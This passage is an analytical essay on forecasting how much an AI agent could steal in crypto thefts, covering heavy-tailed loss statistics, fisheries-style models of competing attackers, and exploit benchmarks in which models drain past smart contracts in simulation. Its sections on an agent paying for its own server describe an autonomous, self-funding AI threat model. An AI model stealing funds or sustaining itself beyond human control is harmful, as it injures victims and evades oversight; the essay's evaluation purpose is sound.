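Averages for a single type of theft can be even less reliable, because each type has fewer incidents. Beyer's 12 phishing and social engineering thefts average $126 million, but one of them is Bybit, and the other 11 average about $6.5 million. A forecaster who used the $126 million average for an agent that is good at deceiving people would be assuming that one in 12 of its thefts is as large as Bybit.

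An unusually large entry may not be a theft. *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) examined 631 incidents from 2011 to 2023. The median loss was $1 million, the mean $86 million and the standard deviation $1,598 million. A single entry of about $40 billion would be enough to produce that standard deviation and would account for $63 million of the mean. Elem and Talmon give $40 billion as the size of the economic collapse of Terra, a crypto project whose dollar-pegged token failed in 2022. If the 631 incidents include Terra, most of the mean comes from that collapse and does not indicate how much a thief could take.

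### Trends that depend on one theft

Frances points out that the total stolen in 2026 was far ahead of 2025 by the end of October, but about 5% behind without the Binance theft. The second comparison excludes the largest theft of 2026 but keeps Bybit, the largest of 2025. Excluding the largest theft from both years gives a different result from either comparison.

| January to October | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
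|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts | $2.51 billion | $8.74 billion | +248% |
| Without Binance | $2.51 billion | $2.38 billion | −5% |
| Without Binance and Bybit | $1.11 billion | $2.38 billion | +114% |

The last row is the fairest comparison of ordinary thefts because it treats the two years alike. A few large thefts still affect it, since 2026 had four other thefts of more than $290 million and 2025 had none. The number of incidents rose from 120 to 325, while the average without each year's largest theft fell from $9.3 million to $7.3 million. A forecaster who looked only at dollars would miss that the total rose because there were more thefts.

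A single huge theft can also distort trends for particular attackers and victims. Chainalysis reports that North Korean hackers stole 51% more in 2025 than in 2024, in 74% fewer known attacks. Without the Bybit theft, their 2025 total would be about $0.52 billion, or 61% less than in 2024. Thefts from personal wallets made up 20% of the value stolen in 2025, but Chainalysis calculates that they would have made up 37% without Bybit. The Bybit theft lowered that share without making personal wallets any safer.

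A cumulative total can also accelerate when nothing about the attackers has changed. Maillart and Sornette (2018), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, show that when α is about 0.7, the total grows roughly as time to the power of 1.4, even if events occur at a constant rate. Doubling the observation period then multiplies the typical total by about 2.6, because extreme events have more chances to occur. A forecaster could easily mistake this growth for a rise in crime.

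### How heavy the tail is

Published exponents are not always comparable. The tail index, α, comes from the survival function, which gives the chance that a loss exceeds x. Some researchers report the exponent of the density, which describes how likely losses are around x. For a Pareto distribution, the density exponent is α + 1, so the mean is infinite when that exponent is 2 or less. Insurance research often uses ξ, which is 1 ÷ α.

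Maillart and Sornette studied 956 data breaches from 2000 to 2008, measuring each by the number of personal records lost. Above about 70,000 records, they estimated a survival exponent, or tail index (α), of 0.7, give or take 0.1. Because this is below 1, the mean would be infinite if breaches had no upper limit. The tail may have become heavier since. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that α fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015, although the very largest breaches were smaller than a pure Pareto distribution would predict.

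Payments to criminals are a closer comparison than records because they are measured in money. In *Averages don’t characterise the heavy tails of ransoms*, Leverett, Jardine and colleagues collected more than 5.4 million bitcoin payments linked to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The mean payment was $801 and the median was $26. For payments above $10,000, they fitted a separate density exponent for each year, which ranged from 2.42 in 2014 to 1.50 in 2017. The tail index is one less than this exponent, so it ranged from 1.42 to 0.50. The mean is finite only when the tail index is above 1, so the fitted distributions had a finite mean in some years and an infinite mean in others.

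Both groups of researchers attribute the heavy tail to differences between victims. Leverett and colleagues suggest that ransoms vary widely because attackers charge what a victim can pay, and wealth is heavy-tailed. Maillart and Sornette note that the sizes of organisations are also heavy-tailed, and infer that once intruders are inside, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If crypto thefts work similarly, how much an agent steals depends mainly on which targets it can break into.

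In *What's the expected loss when Bitcoin is under cyberattack?*, Grobys, Dufitinema and colleagues (2022) studied thefts of about 1.7 million bitcoin between 2011 and 2021. They fitted a power law to the number of coins stolen and found that the fitted distribution had no finite mean. They therefore set an upper bound on losses and calculated the mean under that limit, called a "shadow mean". They concluded that simple statistics understate the expected loss by more than 70%, which would make the true figure more than three times the simple average.

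The study's result is for coins and may not carry over to dollars. The stolen coins were worth a little over $700 million in total, or roughly $400 each, so thieves must have taken many of them when bitcoin was cheap. The data used to estimate the tail can also omit the largest event in a period. The study appeared three years before anyone disclosed the LuBian loss of December 2020, which would increase the number of stolen coins by about 7% but, at $3.5 billion, is about five times the dollar value of all the others combined.

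Elem and Talmon report an exponent of about 1.33 for their 601 exploits but don't specify whether it belongs to the density or the survival function. The mean is finite if 1.33 is a survival exponent, but infinite if it is a density exponent, because the tail index is then only 0.33. In a Pareto distribution with that tail index, the largest theft would make up at least two thirds of the total on average. The 601 exploits add up to $9.60 billion, and even a theft the size of Bybit's would be less than a sixth of that. So 1.33 is either a survival exponent or a density exponent that describes the largest thefts badly.

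Elem and Talmon also present a statistical test as confirming the power law, although its result appears to count against one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted distributions, which here is 0.150, or 15 percentage points, with p below 0.001. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) defines p in this kind of test as the share of artificial datasets, generated from the fitted power law, that fit worse than the real data do. A p above 0.1 makes a power law plausible, and a lower value counts against it. If Elem and Talmon ran a standard goodness-of-fit test, p below 0.001 means that a power law would almost never produce so poor a fit. The losses in their data are still extremely concentrated, but 1.33 is a weak basis for calculating a mean.

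*Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Bundi merged seven lists into one of 1,075 DeFi incidents from 2020 to May 2026, with total losses of $9.45 billion. The mean loss was $8.79 million and the median $0.50 million. He then estimated the tail separately for each kind of project, using only the largest losses. The table shows his ξ estimates converted to α.

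| Type of project | Incidents | Estimated α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 61 | 0.53 | 0.31 to 1.7 |
| Derivatives | 71 | 0.69 | 0.42 to 2.4 |
| Lending | 207 | 1.33 | 0.67 upwards |
| Decentralised exchanges | 341 | 1.39 | 0.87 to 5.6 |

All four intervals include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether any of these means is finite. Each estimate is based on only 20 to 51 large losses. Removing the largest lending theft raises the α for lending from 1.33 to about 2.9. Bundi also found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the large losses about as well as his own model. His data exclude exchanges run by companies, such as Bybit and Binance.

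### Ten random thefts from 2026

Suppose an agent commits ten thefts, drawn at random and without repeats from the 325 incidents of January to October 2026. The expected sum is:

10 × $8.74 billion ÷ 325 ≈ $269 million

The chance that the ten thefts do not include Binance is 315 ÷ 325, or about 97%. Without Binance, the average is about $7.3 million per theft, so the expected sum falls to $73 million. The next four largest thefts still account for much of that sum.

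| What the ten thefts include | Chance | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five largest | 85% | $34 million |
| At least one of the next four, but not Binance | 11% | $370 million |
| Binance | 3% | $6.4 billion |

Nearly three quarters of the expected $269 million comes from the last row. In 85% of draws, the agent takes an average of $34 million, about an eighth of that sum.

A typical theft is much smaller than $7.3 million. Twelve thefts listed by DefiLlama (2026), seven from late August and five from late October, range from about $20,000 to $16 million, with a median of roughly $0.8 million. Twelve is too few for a reliable median, but the figure is close to the $0.50 million in Bundi's much larger dataset.

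These sums are values at theft, and they take the ten successes for granted.

### Expected and typical earnings

An agent can have high mean earnings even if its median earnings are zero. Suppose one agent reliably makes $5,000 a month. Another has a one in 1,000 chance each month of making $50 million, and otherwise makes nothing. The second agent's expected earnings are $50,000 a month, ten times the first's. If both need $2,000 a month for a server, the first can keep running indefinitely. The second has about a 1.2% chance of making any money in its first year, so without savings it will almost certainly shut down.

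An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could support itself needs the median, and preferably also the chance that the agent earns more than its costs in a given month. Someone estimating the damage from thousands of agents also needs the mean, since a few very large thefts could cause most of the damage. The mean also matters to a criminal group that runs many agents and can cover the costs of the unsuccessful ones. A forecast that gives only the median or only the mean will therefore mislead some readers.

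Random draws also ignore skill. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) attributes 79 of the 656 incidents it counts for 2025 to North Korean groups. Those were 12% of the incidents but about 60% of the money stolen. The average North Korean theft was $26 million, compared with about $2.3 million for everyone else. Without the Bybit theft, the North Korean average was still about $7 million. Chainalysis found that from 2022 to 2025 North Korean thefts were concentrated in the highest value ranges, while other attackers' thefts came in all sizes.

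The 3% chance of drawing Binance is therefore wrong for almost any real attacker. It is far too high for an agent that can only find flaws in smart contracts. CertiK's average loss from code flaws in the first half of 2026 is a better starting point for that agent, and would put the total for ten thefts at about $7.5 million. An agent able to break into large exchanges would choose its targets, so random draws could greatly underestimate how much it would steal.

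### Why a limit on losses doesn't settle the mean

No thief can take more real money than the target holds, so the true mean is finite, and a low α does not mean that expected earnings have no limit. This limit does not make the mean easy to estimate, however. The next table shows the mean of a Pareto distribution that starts at $100,000 and stops at a fixed cap.

| Tail index | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $10 billion |
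|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $3.5 million | $7.1 million |
| 1.3 | $0.41 million | $0.42 million |

Both values of α lie within Bundi's interval for bridges, but with the higher cap, the lower value gives a mean 17 times as large. When α is 0.7, raising the cap tenfold doubles the mean to $7.1 million, while the median stays at about $269,000. About half of that $7.1 million comes from thefts above $1 billion, which are roughly one in 790. A record of a few hundred thefts could easily contain none of them, and its average would then be much too low. If it contained one, its average would probably be too high.

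The cap makes a large difference in Bundi's own model. He estimated the annual losses that bridges would exceed only once in 1,000 years. When he capped each theft at the holdings of the largest bridge, the estimate was 32.5% of all the money in bridges. Without the cap, it was 673 times all the money in bridges, which is impossible.

Choosing the cap is also difficult. Past record thefts are a poor guide, since the Binance theft was more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. Holdings are a better guide, but they can be very large. Bundi puts the funds in Aave's main lending contracts at $11.85 billion in June 2026, almost twice the amount stolen from Binance. A theft of the whole amount is probably very unlikely, but the mean depends heavily on its probability, and no past theft from a DeFi project comes close to that size.

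Records of what victims held are also incomplete. Li and colleagues modelled each loss as a share of the target's holdings, but 359 of their 540 incidents had no usable figure for holdings, so they assumed that the thieves took everything in those cases. A forecaster studying an agent that attacks smart contracts can get better data, because the blockchain shows what each contract holds now. The forecaster can then cap the possible theft from each contract separately, instead of using one cap for the whole market.

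## What one more attacker could take

A forecaster who knows what each contract holds still can't tell how much a new attacker would get, because other attackers are after the same tokens. A theft total combines what all attackers took, so one more attacker could do well without raising it much, or could earn nothing in a record year.

Suppose ten attackers steal $10 million in a year, an average yield of $1 million each. An eleventh attacker joins and takes $900,000, but the first ten would have stolen $700,000 of that anyway. The added theft, meaning the increase in the total, is only $200,000.

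Estimating whether an agent could pay for its own server requires the entrant's take, while estimating the extra damage it would do requires the added theft. The $10 million total gives neither figure, and calculating the average yield from it also requires the number of attackers.

### From fishing to phishing

Economists first worked out the difference between these quantities for fisheries. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. He found that catches had not risen for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and that the fishermen earned little (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*).

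Gordon's explanation was that nobody owned the fish. People deciding whether to start fishing look at what the average boat brings in, and they join if that exceeds their costs. They ignore the fact that other boats would have caught some of the fish they take. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch is worth only what it costs to go out. This is an open-access equilibrium, in which anyone may join but nobody gains by entering or leaving. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) concluded that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, meaning no income beyond the costs of fishing.

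The core of his model is two equations, in which P is the fish population, L the catch and E the fishing effort, while a, b and c are constants:

P = a − b × L

L = c × E × P

Putting the first into the second gives:

L = a × c × E ÷ (1 + b × c × E)

The catch rises with effort, but ever more slowly, and it never exceeds a ÷ b. Three years later the biologist Milner Schaefer connected the model to his equation for population growth. In that version, heavy fishing can reduce the yearly catch because too few fish remain to breed.

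Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied the argument to phishing. They treat the money that phishers could obtain as a pool of X dollars, which changes over time as follows:

dX/dt = f(X) − m × H

Here f(X) is the rate at which new phishable money appears, and H is the harvest, the rate at which phishers take it. Each stolen dollar removes m dollars from the pool, where m is at least 1 because people who have lost money tend to guard the rest more carefully. Phishers can sustain a harvest only if the pool stays the same size, which requires H = f(X) ÷ m. As phishers put in more effort, the pool shrinks, and the harvest they can sustain rises, peaks and then falls.

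Phishers join as long as the average return on an hour's work, H ÷ E, exceeds its cost, which is mainly the pay they could have earned doing something else. In equilibrium, phishers' total revenue equals their total costs, so the average phisher earns only about as much as in the next best job. A rise in phishing emails may then mean that phishers are working harder for less money, as trawlers do when they must travel farther for fish.

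Herley and Florêncio also estimated how much American phishing victims lost in a year. Two measurement studies had suggested that about 0.37% of web users gave their passwords to phishing sites annually. They assumed that half of these people lost money, and that each lost $200, the median in a survey by Gartner:

0.0037 × 0.5 × 165 million users × $200 ≈ $61 million

The $61 million figure is about a fiftieth of Gartner's own estimate. Another study counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, and dividing $61 million among them gives about $540 each.

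This estimate supports the theory less than it appears to. Multiplying the median loss by the number of victims can understate the total when a few victims lose far more than the rest. With Gartner's mean loss of $886, the same calculation gives $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because of exaggerated survey answers, but the true total could still be well above $61 million. They acknowledged that their figure might be off by a factor of two or more. They also didn't measure what phishers spent or could have earned elsewhere, so we can't use their data to test whether revenue equals cost.

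Historical cases give some idea of how quickly newcomers compete profits away. Herley and Florêncio cite research on English privateers, who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630. Danger and poor information about Spanish bullion discouraged rivals, and for a time the raiders earned more than the theory predicts. The excess profits were gone within four years. The Klondike gold rush was over about two years after news of the gold reached Seattle in July 1897. An agent with a new advantage might therefore do well for a while, even if the theory is right in the long run.

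### A model with 392 attackers

A small model with invented numbers shows how little a total can reveal. Suppose that attackers could in principle steal V dollars in a year, and that E attackers are looking for it. The total they steal is:

total stolen = V × (1 − e^(−kE))

V is $2,000 million and k is 0.01, so each attacker independently finds about 1% of the money. When several attackers find the same money, only one gets it, and each has an equal chance. Each attacker is a team with costs of $5 million a year, including the income its members give up elsewhere.

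| Attackers | Total stolen | Average yield | Added by the last attacker | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $19.9 million | $19.9 million | $15 million |
| 50 | $787 million | $15.7 million | $12.2 million | $537 million |
| 139 | $1,502 million | $10.8 million | $5.0 million | $807 million |
| 250 | $1,836 million | $7.3 million | $1.7 million | $586 million |
| 392 | $1,960 million | $5.0 million | $0.4 million | About zero |

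A crime boss who controlled every team would stop at 139 teams, where combined profit is highest. If no one is in control, teams keep joining as long as the average yield is above their costs. Entry stops at about 392 teams, which together steal $1,960 million and make no profit.

If one more identical team joins, it takes about $4.99 million. About $0.4 million of that is added theft, and the other $4.6 million would otherwise have gone to the other 392 teams, each of which loses roughly $12,000. The newcomer's take for the year is about $11,000 less than its costs, even though thieves took almost $2 billion in total.

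The newcomer's take doesn't depend on the size of the market, either. If V doubles to $4,000 million, free entry brings the number of teams to about 800 and the total to almost $4,000 million, but each team still takes $5 million. The existing attackers' costs determine what an identical newcomer takes. A forecaster who assumed that each thief's take doubles when total theft doubles would overestimate it by a factor of two.

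Suppose better tools cut every team's costs tenfold, to $0.5 million a year. The number of teams rises to about 4,000, but the total they take rises by only 2%, to almost exactly $2,000 million. Each team takes $0.5 million and again makes no profit. Herley and Florêncio expected cheaper phishing to hurt phishers even more, because in their model additional effort reduces the total. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley saying that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

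These results follow from the assumptions, several of which are doubtful for AI agents.

### Targets that nobody attacks yet

The model fixes V in advance, but what attackers can profitably steal depends on what an attack costs. Suppose a separate group of small targets holds $400 million in total. A lone team would find 1% of that, or $4 million, but would spend $5 million doing so, so no team tries and trackers record no thefts from this group. An agent with costs of $0.5 million could take the same $4 million and keep $3.5 million. All $4 million would be additional theft, because no one else would have stolen it.

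Kirkley expects roughly this when he says that agents can go after people who used to be too much trouble to hack. How much money falls into this group is an empirical question. According to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), TRM Labs recorded 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier six months. More than 100 were smaller attacks on smart contracts. But we can't tell from a record count alone who the attackers were or why they chose those targets.

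The amount available to steal also changes for reasons unrelated to attackers' costs. New users and new contracts replenish it, as f(X) does in the phishing model.

More money on blockchains doesn't always mean more theft, though. According to Chainalysis in Asia Times, DeFi deposits and hacking losses rose together in 2020 and 2021 and fell together in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 and 2025 deposits recovered while losses stayed low. Chainalysis suggests that DeFi projects had become more secure or that attackers had moved to exchanges and personal wallets. An agent that attacks contracts has less to take if the contracts are safer, but if human attackers have merely gone elsewhere, it may face less competition than the DeFi totals suggest.

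### How often two people find the same flaw

Most of what a new attacker steals would otherwise have gone to other attackers only if they would have found the same flaws. In the model, they nearly always would, because any given dollar has about a 98% chance of being within reach of at least one of the 392 teams that year. Studies of ordinary software estimate a much lower chance that someone else will independently find the same flaw.

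*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) examined more than 200 secret exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and an encryption library, and found that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from the samples, since flaws that have stayed secret are likely to be harder to find than reported ones.

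A lower rate of rediscovery changes the added theft even if the total stays the same. The next table compares the original model with one in which the other teams would find only 20% of the money. Both models assume 392 teams and $1,960 million in thefts.

| | 98% found by others | 20% found by others |
|---|---|---|
| Money within reach | $2.0 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Total stolen | $1.96 billion | $1.96 billion |
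| Average yield | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Added theft from one more team | $0.4 million | $4.5 million |

A tracker's data would be the same in both cases. One more team would take about $5 million either way, but with 20% rediscovery, most of that would be new theft, and $7.8 billion would still be available to someone better at finding flaws.

Neither rate applies directly to smart contracts. A contract is usually far shorter than a browser, its code is often public, and anyone who finds a serious flaw may be able to profit from it that day. These features should make rediscovery more likely, except perhaps for subtle flaws and flaws in contracts that hold too little money for anyone to bother reading them.

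Theft lists can't establish how many attackers found the same flaw, because once somebody drains a contract, a rival who finds the flaw an hour later has nothing to steal and leaves no entry. A theft also shows other attackers where to look. After the Balancer theft, the error behind it was public, and anyone could check whether a fork had copied it. Finding a flaw this way is not independent rediscovery, but several attackers may still be racing for the same money.

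### North Korea and free entry

Gordon's argument holds only if newcomers can join on the same terms as everyone else. Crypto theft is much more concentrated than we would expect if they could. Chainalysis attributes 59% of all the money stolen in 2025 to North Korea, and 76% of the money stolen from services.

North Korea's share has also grown quickly. The percentages in this table come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) and *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026).

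| Period | North Korea's share of hack losses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7% |
| 2022 | 22% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 64% |
| 2026, to 30 October | 85% |

North Korea's share of stolen crypto depends on a few thefts. In 2026 it was 76% at the end of April, 66% at the end of June and 85% after the Binance theft. Since 2017 North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in 100 incidents, and five of those incidents account for $9.1 billion. A single group, TraderTraitor, carried out both the Bybit and Binance thefts, according to the FBI statement in NDTV Profit's *FBI Points Finger At North Korea* (2026).

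The amount stolen by attackers other than North Korea is more relevant to a newcomer. TRM Labs counts $2.87 billion in hacks for 2025, of which these other attackers took about $1.0 billion. For 2026, dividing North Korea's $7.4 billion by its 85% share gives a total of $8.7 billion, which leaves about $1.3 billion. The total roughly tripled, but the amount other attackers took grew by only about a quarter, so an agent that resembled them would have had a slightly larger market in 2026.

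North Korea's revenue also probably exceeds its costs. If it employed 5,000 people to steal crypto at a full cost of $50,000 each a year (both numbers are guesses), it would spend $250 million a year, an eighth of the roughly $2 billion it stole in 2025. Even if freezes, laundering and falling prices halved the value of the tokens, the state would have made four times what it spent. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, an essay in the Iowa Law Review, notes that early models predicted the complete loss of rent because they assumed identical participants. Later theory and observation found that some rents persist. A participant with lower costs or better skills can keep making money after the average newcomer has stopped.

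Access to the largest targets is one such advantage. TRM Labs reports that people acting for North Korea met Drift employees in person over several months before the April 2026 theft from the project. A software agent could not do this without human accomplices. It might deceive employees in the same way by video call, but then it would compete with the many people who can also make video calls.

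North Korea's aims as a state also weaken the model. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes its hackers as state employees carrying out a strategic mandate, not criminals seeking personal wealth. Chainalysis's Andrew Fierman says in The Straits Times' *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says* (2025) that the proceeds support the regime and its weapons programme. A government under heavy sanctions has few other ways to earn foreign currency, so it might keep stealing when a private gang would give up.

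Existing attackers may steal less than they profitably could. Chainalysis's data suggest that North Korean hackers carry out fewer attacks after a very large theft, while they concentrate on laundering the proceeds. If laundering capacity limits how often they attack, they are leaving some vulnerable targets alone. A capable newcomer could rob those targets without taking much that other attackers would have stolen, so total theft would rise by nearly the amount the newcomer stole.

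Free entry is a more reasonable assumption for smaller crimes, though some people dispute it there too. In *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, Schneier (2012) quotes an essay in which a few cybercriminals do well and most struggle for low profits. Some of his readers objected that skilled or organised criminals earn hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Their comments are not systematic evidence, but they are compatible with the essay, so low average earnings are a poor guide to what an agent far from average would earn.

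### How an agent might differ from other attackers

The newcomer in the model makes no profit because it is identical to the teams already there. An AI agent might be cheaper, faster or better at finding flaws, and each advantage has a different effect. The four agents in this table all enter the same market, with 392 human teams and a total of $1,960 million. The figures cover each agent's first year, before any humans leave.

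| Agent | Take | Profit | Added theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to a human team | $5.0 million | About zero | $0.4 million |
| Costs a tenth as much | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | $0.4 million |
| Costs a tenth as much and always arrives first | $19.9 million | $19.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Costs a tenth as much and also finds 1% of $2,000 million that no human can find | $24.9 million | $24.4 million | $20.3 million |

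An agent that always arrives first takes four times as much as an equally skilled human team, because it never loses a race for money that both have found. Total thefts rise by no more than if a slow human team had joined, so a forecaster who watched only the total would not notice the agent. An agent that finds flaws nobody else can find clearly raises the total, but that total comes from the year after the agent starts work, and the forecaster needs a figure before then.

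The agent's profit also depends on how many copies are running. Suppose the agents match human teams in skill and speed but cost a tenth as much. Each new agent pushes the average yield below $5 million, and one human team leaves. The number of attackers stays at about 392, and each agent makes a profit of about $4.5 million until all the human teams have left. After that, additional agents divide the same money. With 1,000 agents, each takes about $2.0 million, and with 4,000, each takes $0.5 million and makes no profit. Herley and Florêncio describe the same sequence for phishers who find a cheaper method. The phishers profit at first, then increase their efforts until the advantage disappears.

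That calculation treats the copies as independent searchers. If 4,000 copies of one model all find the same flaws, they can take at most $19.9 million in total, or about $5,000 each.

A forecaster should therefore specify whether the question is about the first capable agent or about a period when anyone can run one. The first capable agent might earn a great deal even in a market where the average attacker barely covers costs. Once such agents are common, their own costs are a better guide to their earnings than the record of human thefts.

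### How defenders respond

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships can break down when a policy changes, because people adjust to it. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to theft forecasts. Past totals reflect the precautions that exchanges, projects and individuals took against the attackers they expected. If cheap agents start robbing small contracts, the owners may fix those contracts, move the tokens or stop leaving money there.

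Chainalysis reports that Venus had started using Hexagate, a monitoring service, only a month before the September 2025 theft from its user. The service flagged suspicious activity 18 hours before the theft and sent another alert when it happened. The attackers' plan might have succeeded a few months earlier, before Venus took this precaution. However, Chainalysis owns Hexagate, so it has an interest in publicising this success, and one case doesn't establish how often such services work.

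Responses like this can reduce the total by more than they reduce the money within reach. If defenders halve V in the model from $2,000 million to $1,000 million, the total falls by 59%, to about $797 million, because many teams can no longer cover their costs and leave. The remaining 159 or so still take $5 million each. A forecaster who saw the total fall by more than half might wrongly conclude that a newcomer's prospects had worsened by as much.

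AI may help defenders respond faster. A project can run the same kind of agent on its own code before publishing it, and thieves can't exploit the flaws it fixes. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders can start first but have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Contracts that nobody maintains will probably stay exposed the longest, since there may be no one left to run the agent or move the money.

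An agent may earn the most before defenders have learned what it can do. Multiplying its average monthly earnings from that period by 12 would then overstate its income for the year, just as the privateers' early profits were a poor guide to what later raiders would earn.

### When a total is still informative

Theft totals provide evidence that an equilibrium argument cannot: thieves have taken very large sums from real organisations that were trying to protect the money. The Binance theft alone shows that a single attack can take several billion dollars. An argument that competition must keep earnings low should not override that evidence, especially when one group has taken most of the money for two years and shows no sign of having lost its advantage.

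Totals also show roughly which kinds of attack cause the largest losses. CoinGeek reports that in TRM Labs' figures for the first half of 2026, attacks on infrastructure and operations made up about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses. Blockaid's and CertiK's figures have the same pattern. An evaluator with limited time could reasonably test whether an agent can carry out such attacks before measuring small improvements in its ability to read contracts.

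A theft total is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what an agent could take. The agent could take more, because earlier attackers may have ignored money that was too expensive to steal or missed flaws that the agent can find. In the example of the small targets, the recorded total was zero and the agent took $4.0 million. It could also take less, because nothing guarantees a newcomer any part of what others stole. For example, an agent that cannot deceive an exchange's staff would get nothing from exchanges, even in a year of record thefts from them.

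The total becomes useful for forecasting an agent's earnings when the forecaster can relate it to that agent. It should cover only thefts that the agent has the skills to commit, and the forecaster needs at least a rough idea of how many attackers shared the money or how many attempts they made. The agent should be similar to those attackers in speed and skill, or the forecaster should have measured how it differs. There should be few enough agents that they don't compete mainly with one another. The total should be recent, and the forecast should cover a short enough period that defenders and rival attackers won't change much.

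If the number of attackers is unknown, it may be easier to estimate their costs. Suppose that people who could earn $150,000 a year in legal work keep choosing to rob smart contracts instead, and spend $50,000 a year doing it. If anyone can enter and attackers judge their prospects correctly, they take about $200,000 a year on average. An equally skilled agent could expect roughly the same at first, whether the annual total was $300 million or $800 million. The estimate should be higher if thieves demand extra pay for the risk of prison, and lower if many of them are gambling on a jackpot they will never win, as Herley and Florêncio suspect of phishers.

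## What experiments and the 2026 record show about new attackers

An estimate based on existing attackers' costs works only for newcomers who are about as capable. Tests that record an AI agent's simulated revenue measure its abilities directly. Real thefts in 2026 also provide evidence, because by then anyone could pay for a model that could find flaws in contracts.

### Tests on recent thefts

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic built with the research training programme MATS, is a collection of smart contracts that people have already robbed. As Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe it, the test copies the blockchain at a chosen moment and gives the agent the contract's source code and balances. The agent then has an hour to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 ether or BNB more than it started with.

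*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports this test, run in May 2026 on 12 thefts that became public after 1 January, the latest training cut-off among the models tested. With eight attempts at each contract, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. DL News reports that one victim, Truebit, lost $26 million in the real theft, so Truebit probably accounts for much of the $35 million. These results are not the present limit, because Anthropic describes two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released.

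Cheng and colleagues also found that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across model releases since Claude Opus 4.5. This is not a growth rate for earnings, since if it continued from $35 million, an agent could take $111 billion, roughly all the money in DeFi, after about eight months. A model that has already exploited every contract in a test also cannot take much more from it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more help in a larger test, *CyberChainBench*, which used 200 past thefts. They told each agent which function contained the flaw and what kind of flaw it was, then gave it 30 minutes to write an exploit. An agent's score is its revenue as a share of the real thief's profit, capped at 100% for each theft and averaged over all 200.

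| Model | Score | Simulated revenue | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

The two GPT models have almost the same score, but one took more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 scored far below GPT-5.4 but took $10 million more. The dollar figures depend heavily on whether a model happened to succeed against the few richest contracts, so they are a poor measure of skill.

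Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about money, and a success rate doesn't measure how much an agent takes from each flaw. In their example, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a token called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also attacking other pools and tokens with the same weakness. A forecaster needs both measures and should check how much of the revenue comes from one or two contracts.

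Models may also remember past thefts from their training data. In CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7's exploit score was 44.9% for thefts before 2025 and 38.8% for later ones. Huang and colleagues assume that none of their models had seen thefts from 2025 onwards. That is doubtful, since Cheng and colleagues tested the same model only on thefts from 2026. If the models had seen some of the 2025 thefts, the true effect of memory is probably larger than this six-percentage-point gap.

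Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, got a very different result in March. They gave five agents six hours each on 22 thefts that had happened since mid-February. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although in a separate test the best model identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases. Some agents did not understand how the contract interacted with other contracts, and some gave up after several failed transactions.

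Better models explain part of the difference, since Mythos Preview was not in the March test. The conditions also differed, because SCONE-bench agents start with a million ether or BNB, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, while agents in the March test had to obtain the tokens they needed. The March test's harder conditions are closer to what a new attacker without money would face, although flash loans can often supply the capital.

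Peng and colleagues were responding to EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February. It uses flaws that auditors had found, most of them before the models' training ended. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in EVMbench's exploit test, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenZeppelin (2026) checked the data and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Published success rates for early 2026 range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the targets and the help the model received.

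### Why simulated revenue is not profit

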